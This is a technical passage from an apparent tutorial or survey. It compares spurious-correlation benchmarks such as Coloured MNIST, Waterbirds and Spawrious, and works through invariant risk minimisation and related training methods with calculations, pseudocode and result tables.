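Because the digit and the photograph always agree in training, nothing in the data marks the digit as the spurious feature, and more data of the same kind would not correct a network that uses only the digit. The dataset therefore measures which of the two features a network tends to use. Methods that work by giving more weight to rare counterexamples cannot help, because the training set contains none. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses a ten-class version with the same perfect pairing in training and random pairing in the test. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious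 Correlations and Compressibility* instead breaks the pairing at a rate of 0.1 in its ten-class version, and at 0.025 in its Coloured MNIST, where the core feature is easier.

This preference can change. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on joined images over several rounds, constraining their weights so that later rounds had to learn something different. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs.

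A designer can also vary the difficulty of the spurious feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a benchmark made from 280,000 handwritten digits, with separate controls for label noise and how well colour predicts the label. It also includes a watermark that the designer can make more complex until a network needs much more capacity to exploit it. A dataset without digits may be enough for a quick check of a new tool. The Squares dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) consists of 64×64 images of a small red square on a background. The square's brightness determines the class, and the background's brightness can be made to follow the class.

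### Backgrounds behind real and generated animals

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two photograph collections. They cut birds out of photographs along hand-drawn outlines and sorted the species into waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, and landbirds. They pasted 95% of the training waterbirds onto oceans or lakes and 95% of the training landbirds onto forests, and put the other 5% of each on the opposite background.

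The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In both splits, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water.

The usual metric is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. A standard network trained by ERM had 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training data, so rare groups barely affect it. ERM's worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the training procedure. It was 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data.

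Waterbirds has realistic images and, like many real problems, a small number of known exceptions to the spurious correlation. It isn't divided into environments, so running IRM on it requires creating environments with different group proportions, as Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) did in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*.

Spawrious has more classes and no cut-and-pasted images. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. A second model captioned each picture, and they discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images in two types of challenge, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version.

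In the one-to-one challenge, each breed has its own usual background. In the easy version, 97% of bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in the other are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. The other breeds appear on their usual backgrounds in the same proportions, with the rest also on a beach. In the test, every bulldog is on dirt, the usual background of labradors.

The many-to-many challenge splits four breeds into two pairs and gives each pair its own two backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches or snow in training, and labradors and corgis only on mountains or in deserts. The test set swaps the backgrounds between the pairs. No training image breaks the pattern, so reweighting cannot help. Lynch and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did, not on a theoretical basis.

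Spawrious is a poor test of IRM's central idea, despite having two environments. Lynch and colleagues intended the change from 97% to 87% as a signal that the background is unreliable. But in the easy one-to-one version, only bulldogs appear in the desert, so in both environments a desert background means the dog is certainly a bulldog, while a beach background leaves each breed with a probability of 25%. The probability of each breed given the background is the same in both environments, so a rule that uses the background passes IRM's invariance test. In Coloured MNIST, the corresponding probability changes from 80% to 90%. The many-to-many version of Spawrious has the same problem, because its pairing of breeds and backgrounds holds perfectly in both environments.

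The one-to-one results fit this reading. With a small pretrained network, IRM scored slightly below ERM at all three difficulty levels (63.8% against 65.7% on the hard version). CORAL, which penalises differences between environments in the overall statistics of the learned features, scored 72.2%. Its penalty can respond to beaches being more common in one environment. That can't fully explain CORAL's advantage, since it also beat ERM on the easy many-to-many version, where both environments contain the same mix of backgrounds.

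Medina and colleagues ran the same methods on several datasets, and whether IRM beat ERM depended on the dataset. On Coloured MNIST, IRM's average accuracy was 65.1% and ERM's was 33.0%, but on the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, IRM's was 64.7% and ERM's was 77.4%. They sampled evenly from the environments for IRM and at random for ERM, which may account for some of the difference. Their ERM score on Spawrious is nearly 19 points above the 58.7% that Lynch and colleagues reported for the same type of network, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

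Lynch and colleagues reported average accuracy. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) added worst-group accuracy, and newer work often gives both. Worst-group accuracy is more informative. In the many-to-many results from Medina and colleagues, ERM averages 77.4% but reaches only 54.9% on one group.

### Rotations, equations and graphs

Rotated MNIST is useful as a control because it has no spurious cue. The usual version has ten digit classes and six environments, with digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. The tester leaves one angle out of training and measures accuracy on it. Every digit in an environment has the same rotation, so the angle carries no information about the label. This is covariate shift, so high accuracy shows that a method copes with unfamiliar inputs, not that it can reject a misleading cue.

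Despite its similar name, ColoredRotatedMNIST, from *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), is a quite different dataset, suited to methods that predict a quantity. The model must predict the angle of a rotated "2", between 0 and 180 degrees. Each of four background colours has 600 training images, 450 of which have angles in the quarter of the range paired with that colour. In the test set, each colour appears equally with all angles.

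*Invariant Risk Minimization* also uses Gaussian data, which involve no images. The simplest version has the same three variables as the earlier regression example, but X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1 in every environment. The environments differ in σ², the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a regression on X₁ alone again gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments.

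In their experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues made X₁ and X₂ ten-dimensional and used three noise levels. They created eight set-ups from three binary choices: whether there is a hidden common cause, whether a matrix scrambles the inputs so that no single coordinate is causal, and whether the noise that varies is in Y or X₂.

Since the true weights are known, the metrics are the error in the causal weights and the size of the weights on the non-causal inputs, which should be zero. IRM came closest to the true weights in all eight set-ups, and in most it was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM. Readers can see directly from the weights what rule a method has learned, whereas accuracy gives only indirect evidence. The labels can also be noisier in one environment without changing the best rule, because extra noise leaves the average of Y given X₁ unchanged. This is impossible with two-valued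 labels, because raising label noise from 20% to 30%, for example, lowers the share of high digits labelled "high" from 80% to 70%.

Spurious-Motif applies the idea to graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges). *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced the dataset. Each of its 18,000 graphs attaches a small motif (a cycle, a "house" or a "crane") to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. In the training set, each motif appears with its matching base with probability b, and with each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. In the test set, the pairing is random, and some bases are larger than in training.

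ERM's accuracy was 43.0% with no spurious correlation in training, 39.7% at b = 0.5 and 33.6% at b = 0.9, where guessing would score 33.3%. Most of the difficulty is therefore unrelated to the spurious correlation, and a gain on this dataset may come from better handling of graphs in general. IRM scored within two points of ERM throughout, but this did not test IRM because its environments were random groups with the same correlation.

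Knowing the motif also lets researchers check explanations. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a method ranks an edge in the motif above one outside it. At b = 0.9, the best figure was about 80%, but no method in the comparison classified more than about 44% of the graphs correctly, so a model can identify the right part of a graph and still misclassify it.

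### The datasets side by side

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Training correlation | Test condition | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digit shape | Colour | 80% and 90% | 10% | Test accuracy |
| Ten-class version | Digit shape | One colour per class | Strong, varies by environment | Colours shifted | Test accuracy |
| Rotated MNIST | Digit shape | None | None | Unseen angle | Test accuracy |
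| Gaussian data | X₁ | X₂ | Varies with noise level | New noise levels | Error in weights |
| Joined images | Photograph | Digit | 100% | One half randomised | Randomised accuracy |
| Waterbirds | Bird | Land or water | 95% | 50% | Worst-group accuracy |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Dog breed | Background | 97% and 87% | Breeds on new backgrounds | Average accuracy |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Dog breed | Pair of backgrounds | 100% | Pairs swapped | Average and worst-group accuracy |
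| Spurious-Motif | Motif | Base | 50%, 70% or 90% | Random (33%) | Accuracy, ranking of edges |

Datasets with the same name can have different settings. The "CMNIST" in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) contains only the digits 0 and 1, and of its four combinations of digit and colour, only green zeros are rare. The paper cites the 2019 IRM paper as the dataset's source, but scores on this version are not comparable with scores on the original.

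The best method also varies between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of natural photographs. It recommends choosing the benchmark most similar to one's own problem, with similarity measured by a statistic K. Computing K requires two models, one trained by ERM and the other trained with more weight on small groups. K is the logarithm of the probability that the second model assigns to the correct labels in the worst test group, divided by the probability that the first model assigns to them. A high K means that much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. K was 0.80 for a version of Coloured MNIST, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++.

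### Two worked choices

Suppose a researcher has invented a penalty that compares environments and wants to know how different they must be before it works. This requires a dataset in which the usefulness of the cue varies between environments, which rules out Spawrious, Waterbirds in its standard form, and Spurious-Motif with random groups. Extended ColoredMNIST with two classes fits well. The researcher should keep label noise at 25% and the average flip rate at 0.2, try gaps of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and run ERM and the greyscale oracle for comparison. The gap of zero is a control, because a method that beats ERM there is getting its advantage from something other than differences between environments. If the penalty works, the researcher can use the scrambled Gaussian data to check whether it has found the causal weights or only a rule that does well in one reversed test.

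Suppose a conservation group wants to fine-tune a pretrained network to recognise species in photographs. Most photographs of each species come from one habitat, and a few come from others. The group has habitat labels but no natural division into environments. Waterbirds is the closest match, with worst-group accuracy as the metric, and the group should lower the 5% share of exceptions if its own photographs contain a smaller share. If they contain none, Waterbirds would favour methods that depend on exceptions, and many-to-many Spawrious is the better choice. Before relying on either benchmark, the group should set aside some photographs from unusual habitats, if it can get them, and compute K on its own data. A value near zero would mean that habitat is not the main reason for the errors, and a ranking of methods from either benchmark would be of little use.

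## Training ordinary and invariant models on it

Training an ordinary model on Coloured MNIST with ERM requires only the pooled images and their labels. IRM also requires a record of which environment each image came from, but it does not require colour labels or any indication that colour is the spurious feature.

### The objective and its practical form

IRM treats a model as two parts. A representation Φ turns the image into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues pose this problem:

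minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The problem has two levels because the constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking one candidate Φ would mean finding the best classifier for each environment and seeing whether a single classifier is best in all of them. This is impractical for a neural network because Φ changes at every training step, so the check would have to be repeated each time.

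The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows as w moves away from the best classifier in each environment. Using the distance between the two classifiers as the penalty works badly. In the earlier Gaussian example, a representation can multiply the spurious input X₂ by a number c, which should be zero. As c approaches zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, so the distance grows without limit. The distance drops suddenly only when c is exactly zero, so an optimiser, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, would move away from the solution.

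Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is how fast the loss changes as w changes. For the usual convex losses, this gradient is zero exactly when w is optimal, and it varies smoothly with Φ.

One loophole remains. A model could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged but pushes the penalty towards zero. Fixing w closes the loophole, and it costs nothing in expressive power because Φ can absorb whatever the classifier would have done. IRMv1 sets w to the number 1. Φ is then the whole model, and for two classes it outputs a single logit, a number whose sign gives the predicted label and whose size gives the confidence. The objective becomes

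minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ,

where λ, the penalty weight, sets the balance between accuracy and invariance. With λ = 0, this is ERM.

Choe and colleagues explain that the penalty measures how much the model could improve in one environment by rescaling its output. If multiplying every logit by 1.1 would lower the loss in an environment, the model is underconfident there and is penalised. For more than two classes, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all the outputs by a single fixed factor of 1, whereas Choe and colleagues give each output its own factor of 1, so the gradient has one entry per class.

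Rescaling is a much narrower test than trying every possible classifier, so a model can pass it without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues' counterexample with 10% label noise relies on this.

### The penalty on the two-bit model

For two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient has a simple form. Write f for the logit, y for the label (0 or 1) and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f) for the probability that the model gives to label 1. The gradient in an environment is then the average of

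f · (σ(f) − y)

over its images. The two-bit model of shape and colour makes this easy to work out by hand.

A model that uses only colour outputs a logit c in favour of the label that the colour indicates. If the flip rate is p, colour is right with probability 1 − p, and the gradient is c · (σ(c) − (1 − p)), which is zero when c = ln((1 − p)/p). The best logit is therefore ln 4 = 1.39 in environment A, where p is 0.2, and ln 9 = 2.20 in environment B, where p is 0.1, so no single value suits both. For a model that uses only shape, the best logit is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10 in both environments.

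On the pooled data, where the average flip rate is 0.15, the best colour logit is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The model's stated confidence is then 85%, which is too high for A and too low for B. The gradients are

A: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087
B: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087.

ERM ignores this disagreement because the two gradients cancel in the average. IRMv1 squares them first, so they add up.

| Model | Average loss | Gradient in A | Gradient in B | Average squared gradient |
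|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour (ERM's choice) | 0.354 | +0.058 | −0.058 | 0.0033 |
| Colour only | 0.423 | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.0075 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The colour model's loss is 0.140 lower than the shape model's. To cancel that advantage, the penalty weight must be at least 0.140/0.0075, or about 19. The same calculation for the model ERM selects gives about 62, because that model has a lower loss and a smaller penalty.

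Training can also reduce the influence of colour gradually, rather than choosing between these fixed models. A model of the shape and colour bits needs only two logits, one for images where the bits agree and one for images where they conflict. When the whole objective is minimised over both logits, the prediction on conflicting images switches from colour's label to shape's at a weight of about 22. From that weight upwards, the ideal model scores 75% in the test, although its confidence still depends somewhat on colour.

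The released code uses a weight of about 91,000, which makes the penalty almost a hard constraint. A model could keep the colour model's advantage of 0.140 only if its penalty, before weighting, were below 0.140/91,000, or about 1.5 millionths. Its gradients would have to be smaller than about 0.0012, some 70 times smaller than those in the table. The two-bit calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect minimisation. A real network has only a few hundred steps to unlearn colour and can also memorise images, so it is not surprising that it needs a larger weight. Still, the gap between 22 and 91,000 suggests that the theory is little help in choosing the weight.

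### The training run

The original code trains a small fully connected network. It has 392 inputs, two hidden layers of 390 units each, and a single output logit. Each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative. The network has about 306,000 weights, or six per training image, which is ample capacity to memorise the training set.

Every step uses all 25,000 images from each environment. The whole run has 501 steps:

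```
for step = 0 to 500:
    for each training environment e:
        f = network(images of e)
        loss[e] = average cross-entropy of f and labels of e
        grad[e] = average of f * (sigmoid(f) - label)

    weight = 1 if step < 190, else 91257
    total  = average of loss[e]
             + 0.0011 * (sum of squared network weights)
             + weight * (average of grad[e] squared)
    if weight > 1:  total = total / weight
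    take one Adam step on total, learning rate 0.00049
```

Adam is a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The code trains the ERM baseline by setting the penalty weight to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. The greyscale oracle also uses ERM.

Using the full data at each step keeps sampling noise out of the penalty. A gradient estimated from a small batch contains this noise, and squaring the gradient makes the noise raise every model's penalty on average. For the shape model, batches of 64 images per environment would add about 0.0035 to the average squared gradient, nearly half of the colour model's penalty for relying on colour. For larger datasets, Arjovsky and colleagues propose computing the gradient on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. The noise in the two batches is independent, so it averages out.

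**Warm-up.** The penalty has a weight of 1 for the first 190 steps. The average squared gradient is below 0.01 for the models in the table, so this phase is almost the same as ERM. The network learns shape as well as colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) shows this with a network trained by ERM alone. After a few passes through the data, its accuracy was already about 85% in training and 15% in the test, as expected of a model that follows colour, but its accuracy on greyscale versions of the images kept rising. The network therefore already has shape features that it can use under the later penalty.

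The jump can also come too late. Once the network has memorised the training images, it predicts each one's training label with high confidence, even when that label is false. Every term f · (σ(f) − y) is then close to zero, so the penalty nearly vanishes even though the network still relies on colour for new images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reported that the penalty fell towards zero in ERM runs, even though it was not part of the objective. It also found that the best time to raise the weight was after roughly 100 passes, just as memorisation began. A user can detect that moment without the test environment by setting aside some images with the average training flip rate of 0.15 and watching for a growing gap between accuracy on these and on the training images. This proposal is based only on observations of Coloured MNIST.

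Lin's (2022) analysis in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that IRM turns into ERM when the network overfits. In experiments, IRM methods that had worked well did markedly worse after a slight increase in model size or a reduction in training data.

After step 190, the code divides the whole objective by the penalty weight to keep the gradients in a reasonable range. This gives the penalty a coefficient of 1 and the ordinary loss a coefficient of about 1/91,000, so for the remaining 311 steps training in effect minimises the penalty alone, starting from the ERM solution. Doubling the weight would therefore change little, but raising it a hundred steps earlier or later might change a great deal.

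### Collapse to a constant output

A model that outputs 0 for every image has a penalty of zero, because rescaling zero changes nothing. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the original result, reports that its most common failure was the network converging to the same output for all inputs. This happened when the penalty weight was too high relative to the ordinary loss, and accuracy then stayed at 50% in every environment.

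The two-bit model explains why. For a model that uses shape alone with logit c, the gradient is c · (σ(c) − 0.75). The penalty is the square of this gradient, which is zero at c = 0 and c = 1.10 and peaks between them at c = 0.52. With a penalty weight of 91,000, the peak adds more than 370 to the objective, while moving from c = 0 to c = 1.10 lowers the ordinary loss by only 0.13. A network whose shape signal is still weak when the penalty takes over therefore falls back towards c = 0. Warm-up works by getting the network past the peak first, so that the penalty then moves it towards the useful solution.

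Sampling noise further favours a constant output. Even with 25,000 images per environment, chance differences between the sample and the true proportions give the exact shape model an average squared gradient of about 0.000009. Multiplying this by 91,000 gives a penalty of about 0.8, six times the shape model's advantage in ordinary loss over a constant output. A network can cancel most of this penalty by slightly adjusting its other weights, but a fixed shape rule would have a higher total loss than a constant output.

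Collapse is easy to recognise from the training logs. Accuracy is within about a point of 50% in both training environments, the cross-entropy loss settles at ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and the penalty is almost zero. The surest check is to print the logits for a few hundred images and see whether they are nearly identical. Test accuracy of 50% is not enough to diagnose collapse, because a network that gives equal weight to colour and shape can also score about 50% in the test while doing clearly better in training.

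With too low a penalty, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* got training accuracy above 80% and test accuracy of about 10%, as with ERM. Its working version raised the penalty weight slowly from zero instead of in one jump, and reached over 70% training accuracy and over 60% test accuracy, though the results varied a lot with the random seed. The author stopped training when the test accuracy looked acceptable, having found no principled way to decide when to stop from the training environments alone. Stopping this way is a form of test-domain selection, which makes the reproduced score optimistic.

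### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2019, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM (by IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Greyscale oracle | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible shape rule | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

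IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. Its test accuracy was about six points below the oracle's and varied four times as much between runs as ERM's did.

The 3.9-point gap between IRM's training and test accuracy suggests that the network still used colour a little. For a fixed model, accuracy changes linearly with the flip rate, which is 0.15 on average in training and 0.9 in the test. If none of the drop is due to memorisation, the network was about 5 points more accurate on images whose colour matched the label than on the rest. The same estimate for ERM is 94 points.

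Arjovsky and colleagues also examined invariance directly by plotting a curve for each environment of how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit. For a perfectly invariant model, the curves would coincide. IRM's curves came much closer to this than ERM's, but they separated at extreme logits, where there were few images. The authors suspect that the sample there was too small for any method to detect and remove the differences.

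These figures are a historical reference point and don't show how well IRM performs when its user cannot see the test environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* warns that the scores in its comparison, which reuses the original hyperparameters, came from tuning on the test set.

### Equalising the losses

Several other methods use the same environments but compare something different across them. That paper introduced two of these methods and ran a third for comparison. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) tested two more. The table gives training and test accuracy in per cent.

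| Method | *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* | Ahuja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 / 17.1 | 84.9 / 10.5 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 / 66.9 | 59.3 / 62.8 |
| V-REx | 71.5 / 68.7 | – |
| MM-REx | 72.4 / 66.1 | – |
| Lowest loss in the worst environment | 88.9 / 22.3 | 84.3 / 15.2 |
| IRM game, fixed representation | – | 63.4 / 59.9 |
| IRM game, learned representation | – | 64.0 / 49.1 |
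| Greyscale oracle | 73.5 / 73.0 | 71.8 / 71.4 |

V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, penalises differences in the losses themselves:

minimise Σ R_e + β · Var(R_1, ..., R_m).

There is an exact reason why this suits Coloured MNIST. Raising the flip rate replaces images of matching colour with images of the wrong colour in direct proportion, so the expected loss of any fixed model is a straight-line function of the flip rate. Two points determine a line. The training environments are at 0.2 and 0.1 and the test is at 0.9, which gives

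R_test = R_A + 7 · (R_A − R_B).

The test loss equals the loss in A plus seven times the difference between the losses in A and B. The pooled colour model has losses of 0.509 in A and 0.336 in B, so its test loss is 1.72. If the two training losses are equal, the test loss is the same. V-REx therefore allows a higher loss in the easier environment to bring the two training losses closer together.

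For the pooled colour model, the variance of the two losses is 0.0075, the same as its average squared gradient under IRMv1. If the losses are averaged, as in the original code, the penalty weight at which the colour and shape models break even is also the same, about 19. This may be why V-REx worked with IRM's hyperparameters unchanged. The related MM-REx replaces the variance with the largest weighted combination of the losses, where some weights may be negative. With two environments, this amounts to penalising the absolute difference between the two losses.

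*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compared IRM and V-REx on three variants of the dataset, in which the training environments also differed in their mix of low and high digits, of particular digits, or of shades of each colour. V-REx did better than IRM in all three. With strong imbalances, none of 340 random hyperparameter settings took IRM above chance, while V-REx exceeded it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials respectively. V-REx's success rates are still low, so these results are better evidence that IRM is fragile than that V-REx is reliable.

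V-REx fails when one environment is inherently noisier than another. When only the noise in Y differs between environments in the Gaussian data, the causal model has unequal losses, and V-REx equalises them by predicting from the effect, X₂, and ignoring the cause. In one such test, its mean squared error on the causal weights was 7.76, compared with 0.04 for IRM. Later methods equalise other quantities. Fishr, for example, equalises the variance of the gradients.

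### Guarding against the worst environment

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest loss over a set of predefined groups instead of the average loss. The obvious groups on Coloured MNIST are the two training environments, A and B. With these groups, the method fails almost as badly as ERM, and its test accuracy in the table is only about 5 points higher in both papers. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a group DRO solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Any weighted mixture of A and B has a colour flip rate between 0.1 and 0.2, which is below the 25% label noise, so colour still predicts the label better than digit shape does.

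Group DRO gives a different result if the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, as in Waterbirds. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are independent, so the shape model has the same loss of 0.562 in all four groups. If the groups are weighted equally, colour carries no information about the label, so no model has an average loss below 0.562. A model's worst-group loss is at least as high as this average, so the shape model is the best solution. Group DRO would therefore solve Coloured MNIST exactly in principle, but unlike IRM and V-REx, it requires knowing which feature is spurious and recording it for every training image.

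Memorisation is a problem here too. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a network that fits the training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so the method has nothing to act on. They had to penalise large weights unusually strongly or stop training early. With these measures, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on their text task and two image tasks.

### A game between environments

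Ahuja and colleagues give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of these classifiers. The environments act as players in a game. Training updates one classifier at a time to lower the averaged classifier's loss in the corresponding environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its loss by changing only its own classifier.

Every such equilibrium gives an invariant predictor, and every invariant predictor is an equilibrium, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. To see why an equilibrium gives an invariant predictor, suppose there are two environments and the average of the players' classifiers is not optimal in one of them, so that a better classifier w′ exists. That environment's player could switch to 2w′ minus the other player's classifier, which would make the average equal w′, so the original position was not an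 equilibrium. The result does not restrict the classifier to a simple rescaling, as IRMv1 does.

In the two-bit model, suppose each player in the game controls one logit for colour, and the model uses the average. Training moves A's logit on A's turn until the average is 1.39, then B's logit on B's turn until the average is 2.20. B's logit rises by 1.62 each round and A's falls by the same amount, so the game never settles. For shape, the best average is 1.10 in both environments, so the game can settle there.

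Ahuja and colleagues observed a similar back-and-forth in real networks. On a coloured version of Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the combined model's training accuracy swung between about 88%, when its predictions followed colour closely, and about 75%, when they hardly did. They stopped training once accuracy dropped below a threshold chosen by looking at the plot, so the final model depends on a judgement about when to stop, much as IRMv1 depends on when to raise the penalty.

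On Coloured MNIST, the version with a fixed representation scored 59.9% in the test, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The paper's own runs of IRM scored higher, at 62.8%, but varied more, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The version that also learns a representation scored 49.1% in the test and 64.0% in training, so it had not collapsed but still relied partly on colour.

### Matching features within each class

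Domain adaptation methods are designed to make a network's features have the same distribution in every environment. Matching these distributions without regard to the label would not stop the network from using colour. Half of the images in each training environment are red, so a feature that records only colour already has the same distribution in both.

Conditional matching, the label-by-label version mentioned earlier, does detect the difference in colour between environments. Among images labelled "high", 80% are red in A and 90% in B, while 75% show a high digit in both. A network that must match its features within each class therefore has to discard colour but can keep shape. By Bayes' rule, if the labels are equally common in every environment, features that match within each class also predict the label equally well everywhere. On Coloured MNIST, conditional matching is therefore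 a stricter condition than IRM's, and shape satisfies both.

When the mix of digits differs between environments, IRM's condition can hold while the conditional matching condition fails. Suppose that 80% of the digits in B are high, while A stays balanced. IRM's condition still holds for shape, but among images labelled "high", the share that show a high digit is 0.60/0.65 = 92% in B and 75% in A. Conditional matching would therefore penalise shape as unstable. A milder change can also violate the matching condition. If B merely has more ones and fewer fours, the share of low digits is unchanged, but the distribution of a real network's logits shifts because the network is more confident about some digits than others.

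Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general version of this objection. Their task has discrete inputs and a fixed rate of label noise, and only the frequency of the inputs differs between environments. The unchanged input is already an invariant representation, so ERM needs no correction. Conditional matching still rules out every informative representation, except for a set of input frequencies that has probability zero.

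## Checking when invariant training helps and when it fails

IRM assumes that the spurious feature's relation to the label changes across environments while the core feature's relation to the label stays the same. Coloured MNIST meets this condition by design. It also has heavy label noise, a single spurious cue and 25,000 images per training environment. A user whose data lacks any of these properties should check whether IRM still has an advantage.

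### Is the core feature already reliable?

When label noise is low, IRM's practical penalty can make a model rely on colour more than ERM does. Kamath and colleagues showed this in the two-bit model, with label noise of 0.1 and colour flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in training. Shape then matches 90% of the training labels and colour 77.5%, so even ERM predicts the label that shape indicates. They compared ERM with exact IRM and with linear IRM, which only checks whether rescaling a model's output would lower its loss in any training environment. IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as the penalty weight grows.

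| | ERM | Exact IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when shape and colour agree | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output when they conflict (shape's direction) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss at flip rate 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss at flip rate 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test loss, flip rate 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

All three predictors are 90% accurate in every environment, so a user who recorded only accuracy would see no difference. They differ in how much colour affects their confidence. (The outputs in the table imply a test loss of 0.30 for ERM, not the published 0.28, but the ranking is the same.)

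A short derivation by Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, explains the result. Write the prediction as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, where X₁ is shape and X₂ is colour. Let a = 0.8 be the correlation between shape and label, and let b be the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. With squared loss, the penalty is zero in an environment when

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

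Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. One solution is w₂ = 0, which ignores colour. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, which gives w₂ = ±0.33. The positive value has the lower training loss, so linear IRM selects it and puts more weight on colour than ERM, whose weight is 0.25.

This predictor passes because two errors cancel. At a flip rate of 0.2, the best outputs are 0.95 when shape and colour agree and 0.38 when they conflict. Linear IRM's outputs are 0.96 and 0.29, so it is slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second. Scaling every output up would worsen the first and improve the second equally, so the penalty is zero. Exact IRM lets the classifier correct each output separately, so it rejects this predictor.

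Adding environments does not help, because the penalty's gradient changes linearly with the flip rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them. With 10% label noise, linear IRM selects the colour-dependent predictor whenever the average training flip rate is below about 0.29.

The extra solutions exist only when label noise is below 14.6% for squared loss, or about 7.7% for cross-entropy, so they do not affect the original dataset, which has more noise than that. If a model trained on the core feature alone exceeds about 85% accuracy with squared loss, or 92% with cross-entropy, that is a warning sign that the extra solutions may exist.

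The harm was milder in real networks. Across 100 runs with random hyperparameters, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original dataset and roughly matched it on the low-noise version. On the low-noise version, each method's run with the lowest training objective had about the same test loss as a model that always outputs 0.

Defenders of invariant training can reply that this is a fault in one objective, not in the general idea. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposed a complementary objective, MRI. IRM requires the average label for a given model output to be the same in every environment, whereas MRI requires the average output for a given label to be the same. Huh and Baidya proved that a practical version, MRI-v1, finds invariant predictors in general linear problems if there are enough environments.

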